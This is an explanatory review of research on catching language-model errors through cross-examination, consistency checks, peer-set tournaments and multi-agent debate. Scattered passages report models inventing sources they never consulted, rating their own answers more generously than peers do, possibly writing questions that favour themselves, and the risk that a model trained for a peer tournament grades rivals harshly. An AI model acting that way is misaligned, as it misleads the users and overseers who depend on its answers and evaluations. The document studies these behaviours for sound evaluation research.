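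The experiments also included deliberately false claims, made by asking GPT-3 and ChatGPT to answer the questions wrongly. One such claim was that the Taurus Mountains are in California. In single examinations, ChatGPT rejected 84% to 98% of its own false claims and GPT-3 rejected 66% to 98%. This is an easier test than catching real errors, because a model told to answer wrongly can often produce the right answer, and will contradict the false claim once that instruction is removed. The set contained no true claims, so an examiner that rejected everything would have scored 100%.

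### What examiners ask

The examiners typically asked six or seven questions. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations and found several strategies, which the following examples illustrate.

| Strategy | Claim | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The first *Fast and Furious* film came out in 2001 | In which year did the first film come out? |
| Implication | Ben Affleck directed *The Town* | Is Affleck known for directing any films? |
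| Decomposition | Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in the Narnia books | What is their birth order, how old are they, and who comes second? |
| Request for evidence | Bill Blake wrote the screenplay of *Cover Up* | Does any documentation support this? |

Some of these questions test the claim better than others. Affleck could be a well-known director without having directed *The Town*, so a "yes" gives the claim little support. The Narnia questions are better because the examinee has to produce a list, and the examiner can work out the answer from it.

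ChatGPT broke claims down in this way in about 75% of its examinations, compared with about 10% for GPT-3. Cohen and colleagues suggest this may explain why ChatGPT was the better examiner. However, the researchers also gave the models different instructions, telling GPT-3 to prove the claim wrong and ChatGPT to gather background information and keep asking until it was sure.

Asking for evidence is risky when nobody checks the reply. In one examination, ChatGPT claimed that Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". It then cited a music database, a royalty agency and the album's liner notes, none of which it had consulted. The examiner rejected the claim because Findon was only one of three co-writers, although the researchers had counted it as true. But when ChatGPT examined its own claim that Lee Daniels was the producer of the film *Precious*, it accepted the claim even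 after receiving a list of six producers. It also did not challenge a false statement that the film had won the Academy Award for Best Picture. The questions were reasonable in both cases, but the examiner judged the answers by different standards.

### Why contradictions reveal errors, and when they don't

A model that makes a false claim can still give the correct answer when questioned. GPT-3 stated that Igor Stravinsky was a Croatian composer born in Zagreb, but when the examiner asked where Stravinsky was born, it correctly named a town in Russia. Questioning can also show that the original claim was a guess, as with Kalai's birthday.

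Cohen and colleagues read cases in which the examiner had accepted a false claim. In about 80% of them, the examinee had also given at least one false answer to the examiner's questions. They suggest that the examinee may hold a set of false beliefs that agree with one another.

One such claim was that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. ChatGPT told its examiner that the shape has eight triangular faces, twelve edges and eight corners, with three edges meeting at each corner. The corners and the faces are both consistent with the edge count. Eight corners with three edges each make 24 edge ends, and so twelve edges. Eight triangles have 24 sides, and each edge joins two of them, which also gives twelve. The error only shows up under Euler's formula, by which the corners minus the edges plus the faces of such a solid must equal 2, whereas here they equal 4. A cleverer examiner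 could have caught the error, but this one did not apply the formula and accepted the claim.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well consistency checks detect errors that a model repeats. They asked each question 15 more times and called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. They tested semantic entropy, a method that treats an answer as doubtful if repeated answers differ in meaning. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

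Among the Qwen and Llama models tested, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining errors. Cross-examination has a better chance of catching these errors because it asks different questions, but it also works only if the model contradicts itself.

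An examiner with access to outside records can find errors without drawing out a contradiction. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had models check citations in legal briefs against databases of court decisions. A database can show that a volume and page number belong to a different case, which questioning a model could hardly establish. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 was only 55.0%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. It was reliable at spotting cases that didn't exist but found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because the page numbers were hard to obtain without a paid subscription.

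### What a second model adds

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists cross-examination under self-checking. When GPT-3 and ChatGPT each examined their own claims, the improvement over asking "Are you sure?" must have come from the questioning and the extra computation, since no second model took part. Cohen and colleagues also had ChatGPT examine LLaMA's claims, but they did not have LLaMA examine its own for comparison, so the experiment can't show what ChatGPT added.

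In *InterrogateLLM*, Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues (2024) ask a model a question, then show a model only the answer and ask it to reconstruct the question. If the original question asked who starred in a film, the reconstruction should name that film. The method repeats the reconstruction five times, with more randomness each time. It then converts the original and reconstructed questions into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measures how similar the reconstructions are to the original. If the average similarity is low, the method flags the answer as a probable hallucination.

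Yehuda and colleagues tested InterrogateLLM on film casts, the authors and publication years of books, and capital cities. They compared it with SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether repeated answers to the same question support the original. The original cross-examination study lacked this kind of baseline. When models reconstructed questions from their own answers about films, InterrogateLLM's AUROC was between 0.003 and 0.035 higher than SelfCheckGPT's. On books it was higher for two models and lower for Llama-2-7B. Working backwards from the answer therefore had at most a small advantage over asking the same question again.

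Using several different models to reconstruct the question helped somewhat more. With three reconstructions of each question about a film cast, the AUROC for Llama-2-7B's answers was 0.825 when that model made all three and 0.840 when Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and GPT-3 made one each. Mixing models raised the AUROC by 0.014 for GPT-3's answers and by 0.033 for Llama-2-13B's. Since the number of reconstructions was the same, the gains came from the mix of models and not from extra attempts.

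Having another model check an answer, instead of the model that gave it, helped in some cases and hurt in others. GPT-3 was better than Llama-2-7B at checking Llama-2-7B's answers about books (0.828 against 0.761), but both Llama models were worse than GPT-3 at checking GPT-3's answers about films. The benefit seems to depend on what the second model knows.

Yehuda and colleagues also found cases in which a model invented an answer and then, relying on the same false belief, reconstructed the original question from it, so the check missed the error. Mixing models made this less common. Tan and colleagues' results give a reason to expect this, since Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Other weaknesses don't depend on which model does the checking. An answer that fits many questions, such as a year, gives too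 little information to recover the original question. A cast list with one invented actor still points to the right film, so the check misses the invention.

The more recent *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review by a second model with review by the model that wrote the work, although the reviewers asked no questions. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Claude's F1 score was 27.1% when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, but the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-5.4's score did not differ significantly from Claude's in a new conversation, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

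The benefit appeared when Song combined reviews. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been a better reviewer. Song's records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw output, so Claude's results are harder to check.

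### Tests on newer models

Newer models still make many claims worth checking. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and coding over several turns. Even the best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, made unsupported claims at a rate of about 30%. Fan and colleagues also note that early errors tend to spread through a conversation. This could affect cross-examination too, because an examinee that reads its own earlier mistakes may build on them.

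InterrogateLLM still works fairly well on models released since 2024. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline on eight open models, including Llama 3.3, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3, with seven test sets that ranged from trivia to code. Its AUROC averaged 0.715, again only slightly higher than that of semantic entropy, which samples repeated answers and averaged about 0.70. Asking models how confident they were did little better than chance.

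CHORD, Deng and colleagues' own method, reached 0.804 and beat InterrogateLLM on every combination of model and test set. It learns from other families of models which patterns of internal activity distinguish true answers from false ones, then looks for those patterns in the model being checked instead of asking it questions. The comparison suggests that a model's internal activity can reveal errors that its answers do not. However, questioning needs only the model's replies, while CHORD needs labelled training examples and access to the inside of the model, which companies with closed models don't usually give outsiders.

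An examiner's success also depends on asking useful questions. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies questions about a model's explanations. In one example, a model has to say which of two charity-dinner guests is "giving": a Jewish guest donating items for auction or a Sikh guest handing out flyers. The model explains that the Jewish guest is giving items and the Sikh guest is giving information, then names the Sikh guest. A good follow-up asks whether donating items implies giving them. If the model says yes, it has to explain why it chose the Sikh guest instead of the Jewish guest.

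Human raters judged whether each follow-up question could reveal a contradiction and whether its expected answer was correct. Llama 3, the best system that used only a language model, met both conditions with 38% of its questions. Many of the rest were clear yes-or-no questions that could not have exposed a contradiction. Villa and colleagues then had the model break the explanation into short statements and used fixed rules to choose which statements to question. This raised the share of good questions to 45%, although the system failed to produce a complete question and expected answer in another 30% of attempts. The study used only 20 starting questions, and the raters did not test how many errors the follow-up questions caught. Even so, the results suggest that many questions in an automated cross-examination are wasted.

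A model may reveal some errors without being asked a pointed question. *Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026), partly by the same researchers as CHORD, describes a model that wrongly named *The Book of Mormon* as a musical about L. Ron Hubbard. Later prompts told it only to continue and to reflect on what it had said, and it soon noted that it had contradicted itself. The paper reports that conversations beginning with a false answer tend to contain repeated reversals of this kind. However, a reversal suggests an error without proving one, because models also abandon correct answers when challenged.

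An examiner's apparent confidence may be a poor guide to whether its criticism is sound. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini argue for a score on a student essay and another copy, the auditor, challenge the argument. They measured each copy's confidence by the probability it gave to each piece of text as it wrote. GPT-5-mini then graded both copies' reasoning and flagged serious failures such as invented evidence, internal contradictions or departures from the assigned role.

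Confidence distinguished the first copy's failures from its sound arguments with an AUROC of 0.804, compared with only 0.634 for the auditor. Each figure is based on a copy's confidence in its own reasoning, so the experiment did not test whether the auditor could spot the other copy's mistakes. Keramati and colleagues suggest that a critic has more directions to choose from than an advocate, so even a sound criticism may contain less predictable text.

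The result comes from one task and one family of models, and another language model judged what counted as a failure. Keramati and colleagues also reported the strongest of many confidence measures, so both figures are probably better than they would be on new essays. If the difference holds for other tasks, a developer could use a model's confidence to decide which answers to challenge, but would need another way to decide which challenges to believe.

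## Tournaments in which models set and grade tests for one another

A cross-examiner tests a single claim and relies on the examinee to contradict itself. In a tournament, a questioner looks for whole subjects in which another model is weak and writes new test questions on them. This can expose an error even if it is consistent with the model's other answers, provided that someone knows the right answer. Most of these tournaments have no answer key written and checked by people, so their designers rely on a panel of models, running code, a collection of documents or the contestants' own judgments, each of which can miss certain mistakes.

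### How a LivingArena match works

In LivingArena, the peer-probing tournament described earlier, one model questions another for ten rounds and then the two swap roles. Before each round, the questioner sees a record that includes the opponent's full answers and the score. It is told to identify the opponent's strengths, its failures and the subjects it has not yet faced. The questioner then picks one of six domains (mathematics, code, natural science, humanities and social science, language, or logic) for its question, and derives the reference answer in steps that a judge can repeat.

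The three outside judges, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.7 and GLM-5.2, check that the question has one objective answer and that the reference answer is right. The opponent answers the question only if all three accept it, and the judges are instructed to reject it when in doubt.

The answerer also has instructions to hide any uncertainty, because the questioner will search its answers for signs of weakness. It must guess when it doesn't have an answer, and a refusal counts as wrong. The tournament therefore can't show whether a model can recognize questions it can't answer.

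| Outcome of a round | Questioner's points | Answerer's points |
|---|---|---|
| A judge rejects the question | −1 | 0 |
| The opponent answers correctly | 0 | 1 |
| The opponent answers wrongly (a hit) | up to 1 | 0 |

In the first eight rounds, the first two hits in a domain earn a full point each, the third earns half a point and each further hit earns 0.2. This discourages the questioner from attacking the same weakness repeatedly. In the last two rounds, every hit earns a full point.

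Chen and colleagues ran the tournament with ten models from four companies. Each of the 45 pairs played four games with ten rounds in each direction, for a total of 3,600 rounds, and each model wrote 360 questions. GPT-5.5 scored hits with 83 of its questions (23.1%), and the judges rejected 35 (9.7%). Its opponents answered the other 242 correctly, which earned it nothing as a questioner. Adding one point for each hit and subtracting one for each rejected question would give 48 points, or 0.133 per question. The published net score is 0.132, or 47.5 points, so one of the hits must have earned only half a point.

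### Good answerers that write poor tests

| Model | Reasoning setting | Hits (%) | Rejected (%) | Net score | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | medium | 23.1 | 9.7 | 0.132 | 98.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 20.0 | 8.1 | 0.119 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | medium | 17.2 | 10.6 | 0.067 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | 7.8 | 10.8 | −0.031 | 96.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | high | 5.3 | 13.1 | −0.078 | 97.6 |
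| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | 8.6 | 17.8 | −0.092 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | none | 6.7 | 22.2 | −0.157 | 66.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high | 3.3 | 20.8 | −0.175 | 88.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | 3.1 | 20.8 | −0.178 | 64.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | high | 4.4 | 30.0 | −0.256 | 91.3 |

Only three models gained more from hits than they lost through rejections, so a model that asked only trivial questions, such as the sum of two and two, would have had a net score of zero and ranked fourth as a questioner.

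Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91.3% of its opponents' questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30.0% of the questions it wrote, a larger share than for any other model. DeepSeek V4 Flash was the second-best answerer, but its opponents usually answered its questions correctly. Still, models that answered well tended to question well. The rankings for answering and questioning had a rank correlation of 0.758 (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −1 means reversed rankings).

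Chen and colleagues read the rejected questions to see what was wrong with them. In some, the model's calculation contradicted its reference answer. The answers to some code questions depended on the version of the programming language, which the questions did not specify. Sometimes the model found a flaw while checking its work and corrected its reasoning but not the question. A test in which models only answer questions would not reveal such failures of self-checking.

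The tournament also has a joint ranking based on Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. The model with more points across both directions of a game wins it. This ranking hardly penalises bad questions, although Chen and colleagues present it as a summary of both roles. If the judges reject a question, the questioner loses a point, and if the opponent answers correctly, the opponent gains one. A muddled question therefore puts the questioner no further behind in the match than an easy one. Apart from the discount for repeated hits, the model that scores more hits wins the game. Estimates from the published rates support this, since ordering the ten models by hits scored minus wrong answers given reproduces the joint ranking exactly. Claude Opus 4.6 comes sixth in the joint ranking, despite being last as a questioner. The rejection rates are therefore a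 better guide to which models write sound tests.

Chen and colleagues also ran six tournaments that each kept to a single domain, with 900 questions in each.

| Domain | Rejected (%) | Hits (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 39.6 | 9.2 | 84.7 |
| Language | 30.0 | 7.2 | 89.7 |
| Code | 24.4 | 9.0 | 88.1 |
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 12.4 | 83.8 |
| Natural science | 18.1 | 4.8 | 94.2 |
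| Humanities and social science | 14.4 | 1.4 | 98.3 |

Logic questions were hard to answer and also hard to write, as the judges rejected nearly two in five of them. In the humanities, the questioners scored only about 13 hits in 900 attempts. GPT-5.2 came first in the humanities but ninth or tenth in every other domain, probably by chance, because there were so few humanities hits.

### Whether the weaknesses are real

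A hit might reveal a gap in the answerer's knowledge, or it might be a chance error. The questioners acted as if hits were informative, staying in the same domain for the next question 20.2% of the time after a hit, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the failures recurred. They used the first two games in each pairing to find domains in which an answerer had made a mistake, then looked at new questions in the last two games. When the same questioner returned to such a domain, the answerer failed 31.4% of the time, compared with 7.1% in domains without an earlier mistake. When the new questions came from other models, the failure rates were 18.3% in domains with an earlier mistake and 3.6% in those without. Chen and colleagues conclude that peer probing can identify persistent weaknesses in particular models.

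The result shows that a hit predicts further failures, even on questions by other models. It is weaker evidence of gaps in particular subjects, because the models ran with different reasoning settings. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with it at the minimum. Judging by the published rates, these two gave about 58% of all the wrong answers in the tournament. The recurrence figures pool all the answerers, so a disproportionate share of the domains with earlier mistakes come from these two models. Even if each were equally weak in every subject, the pooled figures would show mistakes recurring. A fairer test would compare domains within each model. The table also ranks the models as configured, and GPT-5.2 might do much better with reasoning on.

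Few models were good at stumping an opponent again in a domain where they had already done so. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 14 of 25 such attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 8 of 25, and the other eight models on a combined 15 of 75.

The ranking was stable. Combining the six single-domain tournaments gave almost the same order as a tournament with a free choice of domain (a rank correlation of 0.976), and no model moved by more than one place. In another run, Chen and colleagues removed the running score and the encouragement to attack weaknesses from the questioner's instructions. The order barely changed (0.964), although questioners returned to a domain after a mistake 35.6% of the time, up from 24.7%. An extension to 18 models, with five judges and 12,240 rounds, kept nearly the same order among the seven models that took part in both tournaments. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on the choice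 of domains or the wording of the prompt. But all these runs relied on model judges, so the stable ranking does not show that the judges were right.

### Who checks the judges

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that no expert has systematically checked the LivingArena judges' decisions. If all three judges accept a wrong reference answer, they will mark a correct reply as wrong, and the record will show a weakness that doesn't exist. Requiring unanimity reduces this risk but increases the chance of rejecting a sound question. If each judge mistakenly objected to 5% of sound questions, independently of the others, the panel would reject about 14% of them. The panel's overall rejection rate was 16%.

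A weak judge may also reject a question because it can't follow the solution. In the 18-model extension, the three judges of the original tournament competed. GLM-5.2 came sixth, Kimi K2.6 seventh and MiniMax M2.7 fifteenth. All seven models that played in both tournaments finished above MiniMax M2.7, which could veto their questions in the original.

Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain Claude Opus 4.6's high rejection rate, however. If it had been writing questions too hard for the judges, the ones they accepted should have been hard too. But its opponents got only about 6% of those wrong, compared with 26% of GPT-5.5's.

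The medical tournament MedEvalArena provides some of the missing human evidence. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) had six models write multiple-choice questions like those in specialist medical exams. All six then judged every question, including their own. A question entered the exam if at least four models found it logically sound and at least four rated its medical accuracy at least three out of five. Each model kept writing until 50 of its questions were accepted, and all six then answered the full set of 300.

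| Model | Its questions that the panel accepted (%) | Exam questions it answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94.8 | 88.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 | 91.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.8 | 85.7 |
| Grok 4 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 46.0 | 88.3 |

As in LivingArena, some models that answered well wrote poor tests. DeepSeek V3.2 was the third-best answerer but had the most questions rejected. The models differed greatly in how well they wrote questions, but their differences in answering were not statistically significant. The ranking of question writers seems to depend on the model version, the subject or the judges. In LivingArena, the newer DeepSeek models were among the more reliable writers, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the least reliable.

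Five doctors answered 90 of the accepted questions and flagged 17 as possibly inaccurate or illogical. Another doctor reviewed these 17 using OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, and agreed with the original answer every time. Assuming the doctors missed no faulty questions, finding none in 90 suggests that at most about 3% of the accepted questions were faulty. The doctors did not systematically assess the rejected questions, so the study can't show how many of them were sound.

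Strict panels seem to favour easy questions. The six models correctly answered 98.3% of the 79 questions, out of 300, that all six judges gave full marks for accuracy. They averaged 91.2% on the 232 questions that got full marks from at least four judges. Four of the six models were also significantly more likely to give full marks to questions they answered correctly. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 33 percentage points. A judge that disagrees with the reference answer may have found a real fault or may have got the question wrong. If a single judge can veto a question, as in LivingArena, the panel will tend to remove the questions that would best distinguish the strongest models.

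### Answer keys from code and documents

If a question asks what a program will print, a computer can find the answer by running the program. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025), six models set such puzzles for one another over 50 rounds. The questioner wrote a short Python program and nine wrong answers, and the computer ran the program to find the right one. The program had to run without errors and differ enough from the questioner's earlier puzzles. Every model, including the questioner, then chose between the right answer and three of the wrong ones. The models' choices varied with the options and their order, so the researchers repeated each question with different selections until they had a fairly precise estimate of the model's accuracy.

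This arrangement lets a weak model test a stronger one. Gould and colleagues first gave two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, puzzles written by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and Claude Haiku 3.5. The ranking stayed much the same after the stronger models added puzzles of their own. The questioner doesn't need to know the answer to its own puzzle, because the computer works it out. Haiku 3.5 wrote no valid puzzle that it could answer more than 55% of the time, yet its puzzles were useful for testing others. In LivingArena, it would have had to supply a correct reference answer, and the judges would probably have rejected most of its questions.

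The experiment covers few models, and Sonnet 3.5 finished only slightly ahead of the best model in the "weaker" group, so the clearest gap is between Sonnet 4 and the other models. The final ranking had a rank correlation of 0.92 with MMLU-Pro, a fixed multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

Gould and colleagues also report that models can write questions that favour themselves. They kept a puzzle only if the model that wrote it answered it correctly more than 55% of the time, and found that most models then did better on their own puzzles than any other model did. Much of this advantage may come from the selection, which favours puzzles that the model had already answered correctly. A fairer test would use one set of attempts to choose the puzzles and another to compare the models.

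Running the code rules out a wrong answer key, but it doesn't guarantee a good range of questions. Given the choice, the models mostly wrote programming puzzles, although the researchers show that problems in chess or geometry can take the same form. If no model writes a puzzle that tests a weakness they all share, the tournament will miss it. A model that can run code would also solve every puzzle immediately, so the method tests models without that tool.

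Documents can play a similar role for factual questions. *JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4.1 interview other models. GPT-4.1 first asked three questions from an existing test with answers supplied by people, then wrote follow-up questions from the documents behind that test, moving between passages that mention the same people or things. The interviewed model's average score determined whether the next questions were easy, medium or hard. After at most three rounds, GPT-4.1 wrote advice on the model's weaknesses, and the model answered the original questions again with this advice in its prompt.

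Shi and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that the interviewer had found real weaknesses. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, GLM-4-Flash's score rose from 80.1% to 92.8%. On MultiHop-RAG, which tests whether models can combine facts from several documents, the advice changed 17.5% of Qwen3's answers from wrong to right and 11.1% from right to wrong, a net gain of 6.4 points. But the interviewer had already seen the questions and graded the answers, and on a multiple-choice question, even a hint that the first answer was wrong narrows the options. Better scores on new questions in the same subjects would be stronger evidence.

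This kind of gain doesn't seem to require a different model. GPT-4.1's score on MedQA rose from 85.0% to 92.4% after it received advice from another copy of itself. The copy worked from documents and marked answers, which a model checking itself from memory would not have.

### Judging a debate

Many useful questions, such as requests for advice or a story, have no single right answer. Some tournaments handle these by asking other models which answer is better. *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had one model write a question and two others debate it over three rounds. The debaters answered, criticised each other and asked follow-up questions aimed at each other's weaknesses. Five of the highest-ranked models outside the debaters' families then judged the debate. Each judge gave a verdict, read the others' verdicts and could revise its own before a majority vote.

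The researchers compared the resulting ranking of nine models with that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The rank correlation was 0.917. It fell to 0.867 when the judges saw only the debaters' first answers, and to 0.883 when the judges didn't discuss their verdicts. These differences are small, since swapping three pairs of neighbours in a list of nine lowers a perfect correlation by 0.05. Discussion also raised the rate at which two judges agreed from 53% to 64%, but the increase may partly reflect conformity.

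Later results with newer models were much less favourable. Chen and colleagues ran the Auto-Arena procedure on the ten models in their own study and found that its ranking was essentially unrelated to LivingArena's, with a rank correlation of −0.018. Claude Opus 4.7 came first in the debates and seventh in LivingArena, while GPT-5.5 came fifth in the debates and first in LivingArena. Comparing the published debate ranks with the Chatbot Arena ranks from June 2026 gives a correlation with human votes of only 0.32. The newer models had similar scores on Chatbot Arena, which makes any ranking of them less certain, but the high agreement with human preference in 2024 did not carry over to them.

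The rankings may disagree partly because debates reward more than correctness. In Auto-Arena, the best judge writes a reference answer for questions in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The debate results on these questions had a correlation of 0.552 with LivingArena, compared with −0.236 on the rest, where the judges had no reference answer. Without one, a judge may favour a model that criticises confidently or writes fluently but is wrong. But LivingArena excludes every question without a single checkable answer, so it doesn't measure whether a model gives good advice. The low overall correlation also doesn't show which ranking is better, and with only ten models, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.6.

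LivingArena also agreed only modestly with human votes (0.406) and with MMLU-Pro (0.314, on six models). Chen and colleagues present it as a complement to these measures because it also scores how well models write tests.

### Models that grade their peers and themselves

Other tournaments have no outside judges. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), 12 models each wrote 35 questions on facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Every model answered all 420 questions and marked every answer from one to ten. The researchers excluded each model's marks for its own answers, which left 11 marks for each of the 5,040 answers, or 55,440 in total. A model's peer score was the average of the remaining marks for its answers.

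The researchers checked whether these scores reflected correctness by applying the same marking to two older tests with known answers. Across the 12 models, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The marks the models gave themselves had a correlation of only 0.538. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.873. Both tests have been public for years, so some of the models may have seen the answers in training.

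The TruthfulQA result is weaker evidence than it looks that peers judge better than a model judging itself, because the peer scores have two other advantages. Each peer score averages 11 judges, while each self-score comes from one. Almost the same panel also marks every model, whereas the self-scores come from 12 different judges that may differ in strictness. A strict model will look worse than a lenient one, even if neither favours itself. Comparing self-scores with the marks of a single peer, after adjusting for strictness, would show more clearly what an outside judge adds. Also, with only 12 models, the true correlation for self-scores could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.85.

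Most models gave their own answers higher marks than other models gave those answers, though for several the difference was close to zero or negative. The experiment can't show whether this happened because models recognised their own style, preferred reasoning like their own, or marked all answers generously.

Showing the judges the models' names raised some scores and lowered others. The order of the answers may have had a larger effect. When the order was fixed, the model whose answer came first scored 0.39 points higher than it did with names hidden and the order shuffled. But the same model always came first, so the gain may depend partly on that model. The main ranking uses hidden names and shuffled answers to limit both effects.

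On average, peers marked a model's answers to its own questions only 0.04 points higher than its other answers, though Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 lower. In MedEvalArena, models approved questions from their own family up to 11 percentage points more often than expected, but no difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. These results suggest that models favour their own answers more consistently than their own questions.

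Even when self-ratings are left out, a model can improve its position by marking its rivals harshly. The higher-ranked models did tend to be stricter, but this could happen without bias or strategy, since the best model never marks the best answers, which are its own. Correcting for each judge's strictness left the ranking almost unchanged, so differences in strictness probably had little effect here. A model trained to win such a tournament might behave differently.

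Another way to improve peer marking is to give better models more influence as judges. *AutoBench* (Loi, Muià and colleagues, 2025) had 12 small open models take turns writing questions. All the models rated each question, answered it if it passed, and marked all the answers, including their own, from one to five. Each model's weight as a judge was proportional to its average mark so far. The resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.78 with MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.61 when the strongest model, gpt-oss-20b, was the only judge.

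The weighting can't have contributed much to this improvement, because the average marks ranged only from 3.58 to 4.17. The best model therefore had about 9.0% of the total weight and the worst about 7.8%, compared with 8.3% for equal shares, so AutoBench was in effect taking a plain average of 12 judges' marks. The judges also weren't very good at noticing errors. Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 7.6% on MMLU-Pro, had the lowest average mark, 3.58. The instructions allowed no more than two points for an answer with any factual error, so the judges must have treated at least half of its answers as free of errors. Some of the questions may have been easy, but such a high mark for so weak a model suggests that the judges missed many mistakes. Loi and colleagues warn that the models could form an echo chamber, rewarding weaknesses they share.

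Models may also share habits when they write questions. In Agents-as-Peers, one researcher read all 420 questions and found only 346 distinct tasks. Six models wrote the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets in five minutes, and five asked for the capital of Australia. Among the reasoning questions, 38% were redundant. Very few of the questions closely matched items in three well-known public tests, but the models still drew on the same familiar puzzles. Repetition doesn't directly favour any one model, because all of them answer the same questions, but it gives the repeated puzzles too much weight and makes the results look more certain than they are.

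The same researcher also marked 540 answers to 45 of the questions by hand. The correlation between these marks and the average peer marks was 0.520, far below the figures for the two older tests. The older tests compare whole models, and errors about individual answers partly cancel out when researchers average hundreds of them. Peer marking can therefore rank models fairly well and still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Some of the errors were plain enough for a person to catch, including 11 answers that accepted a question's false premise about a conference. Only one person did the marking, so the exact correlation is uncertain, but it is more relevant than the 0.904 to someone deciding whether to trust a single answer.

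## Peer questioning compared with a single model at equal cost

Yilun Du and colleagues introduced multi-agent debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). The debaters were copies of one model. According to Ferreira, Liu and Zheng in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies in these debates than a single copy did alone.

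Later that year, Jie Huang and colleagues compared debate with a vote in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). Debate did no better when both methods were allowed the same number of answers on school mathematics problems, as Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues note in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026). Huang and colleagues also reported that models rarely correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Together with the earlier paper, that result had seemed to make a good case for peers, since another copy might find errors that a model misses in its own work.

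### What counts as equal cost

Because a debate makes many more attempts than a single answer does, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits its gain into two parts:

gain over one answer = gain from extra computation + gain from the exchange

The first part of a team's improvement is the gain that the same computation would bring without communication, for instance through a vote. The second part is any further gain.

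Choi and colleagues compared single answers with debates among five agents across 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate 71.5%. But a vote on the answers that the five agents gave before reading each other's was right 74.7% of the time. The extra attempts therefore raised accuracy by almost eight points, and the exchange then lowered it by about three.

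That vote used less compute than the debate because it stopped before the exchange. A comparison can be useful even if the two methods don't use exactly the same amount. If a method that uses less compute does at least as well as the debate, the exchange has added no benefit. Researchers can show that the exchange helps only if the debate beats a method that uses at least as much compute.

Researchers measure cost in different ways, such as the number of answers, the computing time or the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Debate looks much cheaper if they ignore reading. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds and each reads its peers' answers from the previous round. If r is the length of an answer as a share of the prompt and answer combined, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that the debate uses as many tokens as

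KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r

separate answers. For three agents and three rounds, this is 9 + 12r. If the prompt and the answer are equally long, r is 0.5, and a debate that writes nine answers costs as much as 15 separate ones. If every agent rereads the whole transcript each round, the cost rises to between 22 and 23.

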